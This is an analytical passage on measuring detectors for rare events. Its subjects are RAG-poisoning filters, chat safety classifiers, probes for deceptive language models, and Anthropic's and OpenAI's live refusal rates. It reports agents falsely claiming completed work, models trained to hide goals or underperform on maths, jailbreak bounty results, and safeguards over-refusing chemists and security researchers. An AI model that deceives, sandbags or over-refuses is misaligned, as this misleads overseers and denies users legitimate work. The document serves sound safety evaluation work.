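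Many tests of these filters use PoisonedRAG, a public attack whose code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that at least eight used such passages. On the general documents, a rule that mainly checks whether a passage contains the question caught every planted passage, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

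When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and left the rest of each passage unchanged, that rule missed 88% of the passages. The miss rate of RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt from its description, rose from 19% to 76%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so counting the harmless documents it removed would not have revealed the increase in misses.

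Other filters depended much less on the question. Kumar and Sahaym ran the original code of two of them, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, on the same planted passages. In the main comparison, deleting the question lowered the share removed from 99.6% to 98.0% for TrustRAG and from 88.4% to 83.0% for RAGDefender. Both filters look for groups of similar documents, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for each question. Relying on that similarity may be another shortcut, which deleting the question doesn't test.

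Document length was a shortcut in the medical test, where every planted passage was shorter than nearly all of the real documents. A filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves caught all the planted passages. After they gave the planted passages the same range of lengths as the real documents, the filter missed 98.6% of them. Its AUROC was still 0.953, and a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-positive rate would have missed only 32%. Most of the misses were therefore due to the threshold, as with the embedding detector in unfamiliar fields of work. When they removed both the length difference and the question, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is close to chance, so changing the threshold could not have helped.

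They then retrained the filter without document length as an input. This cut misses from 98.8% to 2.6% on a version of the test with matched lengths. The original filter had apparently learned that longer documents were safe, and this outweighed the other available evidence. That evidence included the question, however, which is also a shortcut, and the retrained filter may have depended on it.

Kumar and Sahaym generated the medical passages from a published template. A different model trained on the same inputs still caught every planted passage after the lengths were matched. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a good AUROC while its threshold becomes useless, but not how often this happens to filters in use.

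### Chat safety classifiers

Detectors of malicious chatbot prompts also do worse on sources they weren't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets. In the usual test, which mixes all the sources and holds back some prompts from each, a probe on the Llama 3.1 8B model had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one source at a time, trained the probe on the others, and tested it on the missing one. The AUROC over all the left-out sources was 0.912. Across four language models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower in this second test than in the usual one.

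Many of the data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the source can predict the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time. However, the gap remained when Fomin looked only at data sets containing both kinds of prompt. Disabling 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts barely changed the result, much like deleting the digits from AgentDrift. Fomin doesn't claim to have shown that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

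The separate results for each source may be more useful to a company than the overall AUROC. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a harmless set of general questions and instructions, but 17.4% of a set of business emails. A company that tested the probe on the first set and then used it on email could get about 40 times as many false alarms as it expected. On the sets containing only malicious prompts, true-positive rates ranged from 43% to 99%. Results also varied with the language model, as a probe on Llama caught 99% of the attacks in one left-out set, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

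Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead tested ten released guard models as their developers had trained them. The test used 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the guard models' training data.

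These gaps are hard to interpret because the two sets contained different proportions of harmful prompts. By the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A model that flagged nothing would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even if it had seen neither set before. Conversely, a model that flags too much would do better on the new prompts, so a small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. Qwen3Guard's decline is too large for the different proportions to explain. Whichever prompts it got wrong, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. But Young designed the new prompts to be difficult, so Qwen3Guard might have done worse on them even if it had never seen the public ones.

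A cleaner comparison keeps the same harmful examples and changes only the harmless ones. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* with a detector of attempts to get harmful answers over several messages. They compared 537 attack conversations first with 183 harmless ones that a language model had written about topics such as cooking and travel, then with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, the public set that Anthropic uses for its thresholds. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

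The real conversations were both longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and content. This detector uses the highest score from any three consecutive user messages, which gives a long conversation more chances to cause a false alarm. That can't fully explain the increase, because the false-positive rate also rose from 15.3% to 90.7% in a version that scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues also found some real attacks among the WildChat conversations they counted as harmless, but a few mislabelled attacks would raise the false-positive rate only slightly, far too little to account for 91%.

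Some thresholds set on synthetic data carry over to real conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set thresholds to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a synthetic set, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 chatbot conversations that people had shared. Two detectors raised no false alarms. A third flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the conversations, depending on which version of the synthetic set was used to choose its threshold.

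The two results with no false alarms are weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. One of the detectors had a threshold of 0.994 in the first version, and the study attributes its lack of false alarms largely to a component that gives little useful information on long harmless conversations. The researchers had also removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many hard negatives, such as the nurse's question about fatal doses. Even if the remaining conversations were a random sample of live traffic, 1,000 of them without a false alarm would only show that the false-positive rate is probably below about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million conversations.

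## Detectors trained on staged examples of the rare event

Sheta and colleagues could replace synthetic harmless conversations with real ones because those are plentiful. Real examples of the rare event are much harder to get. Someone building a fall detector may have to monitor elderly people for months to record a few falls, and nobody has a large collection of AI models that lie without being told to. Developers therefore stage the event. Volunteers fall on purpose, researchers instruct a model to lie, or a language model writes the record of an attack that never happened.

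Staging mainly makes the measured true-positive rate unreliable. If every positive in a test is staged, the test measures only how often the detector flags staged events. The developer can still measure the false-positive rate on real negatives, but has no real positives on which to measure misses. If the training positives are staged too, the detector may learn to recognise the staging, and then it will do very well in the test but miss the real event.

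### Falls in the laboratory and at home

Most fall detectors read an accelerometer worn on the body. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 detection methods, most already published, on falls recorded in real life. The participants included seven women and two men with an average age of 66, according to the review *Challenges, issues and trends in fall detection systems*. On average, the methods caught 57% of the falls and correctly ignored 83% of other activity. The standard deviations were 27 and 30 percentage points, so some methods did far worse than average. The same review lists a detector that caught 98.6% of falls in a test on eight people aged 19 to 28, whose falls were presumably staged.

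*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports that the best of 13 methods caught 83% of 29 falls and raised 0.21 false alarms an hour, or about five a day. The false-alarm rate comes from only about 24 hours of ordinary activity, and with so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from two to 12 a day.

That later study trained its own detector entirely on laboratory falls and tested it on older adults. The detector caught eight of ten real falls and raised between 1.2 and 3.6 false alarms a day, in two sets of recordings lasting 214 and 172 hours. The researchers partly credit better staging, because their volunteers had acted out the most common circumstances in which older people fall. But with only ten falls, the true-positive rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the test can't show that this detector beats the earlier one. Even with a specificity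 of 99.9%, the detector would raise between 45 and 135 false alarms for each fall it caught if its wearer fell once a month.

*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) found that most developers still relied on falls simulated in the laboratory, and that their detectors did poorly when retested on real data. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) used 143 real falls, the largest collection at the time, to both train and test detectors. Even with that many falls, a measured true-positive rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

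### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Researchers can usually agree on whether someone fell, but it is harder to establish that a language model lied, because a lie is usually defined as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute staged lies in two ways to test whether detectors that work on one kind also work on the other.

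For the first kind, they asked 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked those again with a prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying. Their test set had about 5,000 answers and 64 prompts of each type.

For the second kind, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One answers as if the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. The researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers under those instructions, and trained the model to give the same answers without them. They used seven behaviours and two versions of the Qwen model, and dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model didn't lie consistently.

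| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies, median | Prompted lies, the two Qwen models | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations throughout the answer | 0.85 | 0.84 and 0.95 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.88 and 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
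| Judge | The model's written reasoning and answer | 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

*All figures are balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. The judge's median for prompted lies is calculated from the study's results by model.*

If the first three detectors kept their intended false-positive rate of 1% on the trained models, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would catch 5% of the lies, and one with 0.65 would catch 31%.

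The lies in the table differ in content as well as in how they were produced, so the detectors' lower scores on trained models may not be due to training. The prompted models give wrong answers to trivia questions, and the trained ones deny something about themselves. Cooney and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of content by giving an untrained Qwen model the instructions for the gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51 on these prompted lies, so they failed even without training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained model.

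On the prompted trivia lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trained liars all came from two closely related models, so a developer can't tell from these results whether detecting them will also get easier as models improve.

### Why the judge had an advantage

The trained models write out their reasoning before they answer. Cooney and colleagues used this reasoning to check that a model held the hidden belief, and discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. In the gender case, the model might write that the user is female and that its answer should deny knowing this.

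They also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked the gender models to translate a sentence into French, where its grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on the older Qwen version used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks, and those built on the newer version in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

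The first check favours the judge, a language model that reads the same reasoning and rates how likely the answer is to be a lie. A filter kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the lie, so the check didn't test the judge on lies whose reasoning looked honest. The judge's results on the prompted lies suggest how much it depends on revealing reasoning. It scored at least 0.85 on nearly all the models that write out their reasoning, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't.

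### More staged examples and more kinds of them

Broader training data might help if detectors fail because they learned from one narrow kind of staged lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

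With the standard wording, the average AUROC over ten sets of deceptive answers was 0.689. On one set, in which models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew, it was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of the same set they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, though the probes may have relied partly on shortcuts. Choosing the best wording for each set raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results.

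In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half contain a falsehood, which is usually evident from the transcript, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. The team trained several types of probe on these transcripts and tested them on AI agents doing office work, some of which were instructed to carry out a secret second task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the largest Qwen model. These agents were also following instructions, so the result shows that the probes can generalise from one kind of staging to another.

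When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000, AUROC rose for all 12 combinations of probe and model, but by no more than 0.01 in ten of them. Gains this small can still matter when AUROC is already close to 1, since going from 0.977 to 0.987 removes over 40% of the ranking errors.

Adding more families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed helped even less, with a clear improvement in only 16 of 108 comparisons. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. One reason may be that many of the families are similar. Nineteen of the 28 take an existing data set and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the test on agents also ended with an added question.

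Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on seven of the trained liars from the UK study. Their main probe, a small neural network that reads six layers of the model, had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the UK study's "Did you lie?" probe. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the training data. Simple probes trained on the same transcripts, but reading one layer each, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, so at the worst layer the larger data set brought no improvement over the UK probe. The two studies also used different questions and honest answers.

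The 0.94 also comes from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. When they removed the reasoning, asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and added an eighth trained liar of their own, the median AUROC was 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the true-positive rate ranged from 5% for the maths model to 94% for the new one, with a median of 40%. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie, there would be 500 false alarms for every lie caught at the median rate. A much simpler method, which only compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a true-positive rate of 39%.

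### Lies that nobody asked for

One test by Hollinsworth and colleagues used examples closer to naturally occurring ones. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to six models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers on such topics without being told to. The team set the probes' thresholds to flag 5% of honest training transcripts. On the four larger Qwen models, the main probe caught 86% to 100% of the false answers, with a false-positive rate of at most 4%. On another model, Kimi K3, it caught all of them, while a set of simple linear probes caught 17%.

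The test behind these good results used only clear-cut cases. A language model scored each answer for falsehood from 0 to 100, and the team kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The test resembles trying out a cancer marker only on patients with advanced cancer and healthy volunteers, and the probes may do worse on answers that mix truth and falsehood.

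Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, instead put agents under pressure and watched whether they deceived the user. The agents did tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps while something went wrong or diverted them from the task. In one case, an agent ran out of permitted searches, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted removed. Among the runs that could be judged, deception rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

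The researchers trained three probes, one each for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and tested them on runs by Gemini models. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but the number of runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims caught, of 37 | All deceptive runs caught, of 39 | Honest 16-turn runs flagged, if turns are independent |
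|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) | 56% |

A developer who chose the 2% threshold and then had to halve the false alarms would lose two-thirds of the catches. Even the 2% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues count false positives per turn but catches per run, and the runs averaged 16 turns. The last column, which is not from the study, shows how many honest runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm. With only 37 positives, the true rate behind the 56.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

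The second column of catches comes from a combined detector that flags a run if any of the three probes flags it. Zhang and colleagues had few real examples of concealment and evasion, so they had a language model write some for training. At a 2% false alarm rate, the combined detector found 14 runs instead of 21, even though it had two more to find. This is probably because each probe needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined rate that low.

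All three probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. The results therefore show that a detector can find signs of deception in transcripts, but they are not evidence about what happens inside the model that deceived the user.

### Were the labels wrong?

When a lie detector fails to flag a falsehood that a model was trained to say, its developer can argue that the model wasn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence by rote, and in either case the detector would be correct not to flag it.

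The objection has some support. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that had earlier been trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of new tasks. Many of these models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is also unreliable when asked about itself. Without any such training, it answered that it had four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

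They also checked part of Liars' Bench, an earlier test set on which lie detectors often did little better than chance. In that part, a model counts as lying if it answers a science question correctly in a harmless context and incorrectly in a harmful one. An AI checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers.

Errors on this scale lower a detector's score, but they can't explain results near chance. Suppose a share *w* of the labelled lies are honest and all the other labels are right. A perfect detector would then flag a share 1 − *w* of the labelled lies and none of the honest answers:

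balanced accuracy = 1 − *w*/2

If 34% of the responses labelled as lies were honest, a perfect detector would still score 0.83. It would score 0.52 only if 96% were honest. That could happen if a trained model had no hidden belief, since all its labels would then be wrong, but the UK team's checks make this unlikely for most of the team's models. Later results on the same models also make it unlikely, because a probe could hardly reach a median AUROC of 0.94 if the labels were meaningless.

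A probe might still separate the two groups of answers by topic, since the lies are about the model's own secret and the honest answers are about other things. Hollinsworth and colleagues' eighth liar partly tests this. They trained it to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users of a free version, and to deny this to everyone. The denial is a lie to a business customer but honest to a free user. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for denials to business customers and 0.745 for denials to free users. If the probe responded only to lying, the second figure should be close to 0.5, so topic or something else probably contributes. But at the threshold for a 2% false-positive rate, it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users.

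The maths model is the most disputed case. The main probe's AUROC was only 0.63, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when nothing in the conversation reminds it of the goal. When they added an earlier exchange in which the model had deliberately answered a maths question wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But this addition raised the AUROC for all eight models, and the team had kept only denials that the model gave just after stating the goal in its reasoning. Their explanation may be correct, but they proposed it after the probe had failed, and a developer could excuse almost any miss in the same way. To prevent this, researchers could decide what counts as evidence of belief before they run the detector.

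*AgentDecept* avoids most of this problem by defining deception by comparing what an agent reports with the record of what it did. An agent that reports deleting emails when it deleted none has misled the user, whatever it believed. Reviewers at the chatbot company can likewise judge whether an answer is harmful without knowing what the model believed.

### What staged positives can establish

If the labels are sound, staged positives can reveal a detector's failures, but they can't show that it has none, and neither can a second curated set. Staged positives can also show which of several detectors does best on the same cases, although their ranking may change with another kind of staging.

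Staged examples can't supply a true-positive rate for real use, however many there are. For a claim about new kinds of lies, the relevant sample size is the number of kinds tested, not the number of transcripts. If a detector worked on all seven behaviours in the UK study, and those seven were a random sample of all hidden behaviours, it could still miss up to 35% of behaviours. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose behaviours that they could think of and verify. Cooney and colleagues point out that such testing is circular. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie by some other method, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect.

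A developer with only staged positives can at least report the true-positive rate for each kind of staged example at one fixed threshold. The 5% rate for the maths model is a more useful warning than the median of 40%, because nobody knows which kind a real lie will resemble.

A few dozen real cases can be enough to expose an inflated detection rate. A fall detector that caught 98% of falls would miss five or more out of 29 in only about one test in 4,000. The best method tested on Bagalà and colleagues' recordings missed about five of the 29 real falls. A developer who obtains a few dozen real cases may therefore learn more by keeping them for testing than by adding them to thousands of staged ones in the training data.

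## Measurements on the live traffic of AI systems

A company that runs a chatbot has access to its users' conversations, which outside researchers usually lack. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements from live traffic. These measurements are good evidence of how often a safeguard interrupts ordinary users, but much weaker evidence of how many harmful conversations it misses.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

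Anthropic's weapons detectors for its Claude models began as a prototype, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics, and had a language model write example prompts and answers for each topic. They trained one detector to read users' prompts and another to read Claude's answers as it produced them. The training data also included harmless examples from contractors, but none from real use.

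The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The team had put resistance to attack ahead of everything else when they designed it and set its thresholds. They then offered rewards to anyone who could get past it. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

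The team then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. An improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Another, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.59 points, or 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations.

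The paid attackers did not test the detectors with low refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues instead tested the chemical-weapons version on automatically generated attacks, and the protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the detectors. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one detector could both withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and rarely block ordinary users' requests.

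### A month of shadow deployment

Anthropic later tested one system in both ways. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran it in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. An activation probe scored every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier, a language model trained for the task. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

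The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic. The system therefore flagged fewer than 1% of the queries that the probe passed on. It needed about a fortieth of the extra computing that Anthropic's earlier single classifier used.

Like Google DeepMind's cascade, this one can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low. Such an exchange looks the same in the log as the many harmless ones.

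A month of traffic also gives a much more precise estimate of the flag rate than a small sample does. At a rate of 0.05%, a detector would flag only two or three of the 5,000 conversations in the 2025 test. But shadow deployment doesn't show how people react to a refusal. Someone who is wrongly refused may reword the question or leave, so the traffic may change once the detector starts blocking answers.

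### Four live refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier ones. In the last column, a high-risk attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Claude model protected | Extra computing, relative to the older design | Live refusal rate | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate detectors for prompts and answers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
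| One detector for the whole exchange | Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | Opus 4 | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first three systems all refused a smaller share of live traffic than the 0.1% target that Anthropic had set on WildChat. WildChat's public chats were thus a usable stand-in for live traffic, and the error meant fewer refusals for users.

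Anthropic applied the 0.1% target to its larger model alone, and the cascade of two language models refuses only what both flag, so the cascade's refusal rate could be no higher than the larger model's. This explains part of the gap for the cascade, but it can't explain the gap for the single detector. Another possible cause is that WildChat's users asked about dangerous subjects more often than Anthropic's customers do.

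### Why 0.38% and 0.073% are different measurements

Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as substantially lower than the 0.38% from 2025. That would mean refusals fell by 87%. But their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, which would make the fall only about a third. The two figures for the older design, 0.38% and 0.073%, come from different detectors and different ways of counting.

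| | The 0.38% figure | The 0.073% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit on WildChat refusals when choosing thresholds | 0.5 extra points for multi-turn chats, 5% for single-turn chats | 0.1% |
| Claude model protected | 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Sonnet 3.7 |
| What Anthropic counted | Added refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations | Refused queries in the first week of live use |

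The later version covered more topics and still refused less, so the tighter limit on refusals probably explains much of the difference. But the change of unit from conversations to queries could account for the whole gap. If a "query" is a single message, conversations have five messages on average, and each affected conversation has one refusal, then 0.38% of conversations is 0.076% of queries.

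The four rates in the comparison may not be fully alike. An appendix describes them all as coming from the first week after each deployment, but the main text attributes the 0.05% to a month in shadow. The systems also protected different Claude models, whose users may ask for different things. The rates are therefore not enough to conclude that the newest system is worse for users (0.050% against 0.036%) or almost eight times better (0.05% against 0.38%).

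### What a flag rate of 0.05% reveals

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that the detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations and flags 0.05% of all conversations. In a million conversations, it raises 500 flags, of which 95 are correct and 405 are false. Its precision is therefore 19%, which is still far higher than the 0.47% precision of the company's detector in the earlier example.

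The prevalence and the 95% are assumptions, and other values fit the same flag rate. Each row of this table has 500 flags per million conversations:

| Harmful conversations per million | Share caught | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 481 | 4% | 1 |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 405 | 19% | 5 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 480 | 4% | 80 |
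| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 95% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 550 |

The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be: even if every flag were wrong, it would be about 0.05%. This is a strong result for a rare-event detector, and Anthropic could obtain it without anyone reading a conversation.

But a detector with this flag rate could miss one harmful conversation or 550. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged queries were harmful. Anthropic's staff could estimate the precision by reading a sample of them, but this wouldn't show how many harmful conversations the detector missed. The detectors in the first and third rows have almost the same precision, yet one misses a single harmful conversation and the other misses 80.

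A detector's flag rate can reveal that it misses harmful conversations if someone knows how common those conversations are from another source, such as a random audit of unflagged conversations. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful and the detector flags only 500, it must miss at least half of the harmful ones.

### What paid attackers can show about misses

To find misses, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest system and found one high-risk attack. Nobody got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

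The newest system had the lowest attack rate of the four, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. The counts are too small to establish that the newest system is harder to attack. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the newest would still account for at most one of their 14 combined high-risk attacks about 15% of the time.

Anthropic calculated the figure of 0.005 per thousand by dividing the number of broadly successful attacks by the number of messages that attackers sent, many of which were failed experiments, so it is not a miss rate. An attack that got answers to four of the eight questions would not count as broadly successful. The true-positive rate for harmful users on live traffic could be higher, because most of them may not try to hide what they want, or lower, because thousands of people can copy a successful method.

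Paid attacks test a detector against attempts that may not appear in ordinary traffic for months. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure to find one is less conclusive. Participants in the reward programme attacked the cascade of two language models and found no attack that drew out nearly complete answers to every question. Experts outside the programme did find attacks that worked across the questions, though with substantial effort.

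### Chemists get more of the refusals

A low flag rate is an average over all users, most of whom never mention anything close to a forbidden topic. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons detectors on three sets of harmless chemistry questions. The detectors flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the detectors blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused on its own.

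The 3.4% figure is the most relevant to ordinary users, because those questions came from people using a chatbot. It is about nine times the 0.38-percentage-point increase on general traffic. The 26% figure is probably a better guide for professional chemists, though exam questions are a poor sample of their work. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones with the same resistance to attack, so some of the problem may be a lack of chemical knowledge.

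Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than two larger classifiers did, even though they had set all three thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Someone who compared the detectors only on general chats would miss this difference.

In the earlier example with 405 false flags per million, the false-positive rate is 0.04%. If all those flags fell on the 1% of conversations about chemistry and biology, the rate for those conversations would be 4%. A researcher who had 100 such conversations a month would expect four wrongful refusals a month, while someone who asked only for recipes would get none.

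### Blocking security researchers

This difficulty is greater in computer security, because people who repair software and people who attack it may ask identical questions. When OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it warned that its safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether legitimate users could still "complete normal work reliably and efficiently", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*.

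In August, OpenAI released a version of its model for vetted security professionals. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of higher-risk requests, such as ones about chaining several software flaws together, this version completed 95% of requests, while the standard version with its safeguards completed 1.5% (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often*, 2026).

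The standard version refuses more than 98% of the requests in the benchmark. These refusals would all be errors if every request came from an honest professional, but OpenAI chose the requests because they are risky, and it can't tell from the text alone who is asking. Refusing a stranger and helping a vetted professional with the same request may both be correct. Still, the benchmark shows that a professional without vetted access would find the standard version almost useless for this kind of work.

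For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tightens its rules for accounts that it considers higher risk, refusing a broader range of their cybersecurity requests. The cost rule for thresholds supports this, because a request from a group with more attackers is more likely to be harmful. But an honest user whom OpenAI has put in the wrong group will get many more refusals, and a single flag rate for all accounts would hide this.

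A warning and a benchmark don't show how many blocks were wrongful. To count those, a company would have to find out what its blocked users were trying to do. The users know their own intent, but they can't see the detector's score or compare their case with anyone else's.

### Measuring conversations that almost never happen

Some companies use detectors to estimate how common an event is, as well as to block it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of conversation:

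| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them significantly. In a footnote, it adds that it has to accept some false positives for its system to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

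Small differences in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated prevalence of a rare event. If a detector flags 0.01% of messages and catches 80% of the real cases, the prevalence is roughly the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by 0.8. With a false-positive rate of 0.005%, about 0.006% of messages are real cases. With a rate of 0.009%, about 0.001% are. Four more false positives per 100,000 messages therefore cut the estimate to a fifth. OpenAI doesn't report its detectors' error rates or say whether it corrected its estimates for them.

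Counting users instead of messages magnifies the effect of false flags, since one can be enough to add a person to the total. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 and each user sent 50 messages a week, one flag per user would be enough to wrongly count about 0.05% of users each week. That is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania. OpenAI may well use a stricter rule for counting users, but the example shows how low a detector's false-flag rate has to be.

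Human labels don't fully solve this, because clinicians who rated whether ChatGPT's responses to such conversations were desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

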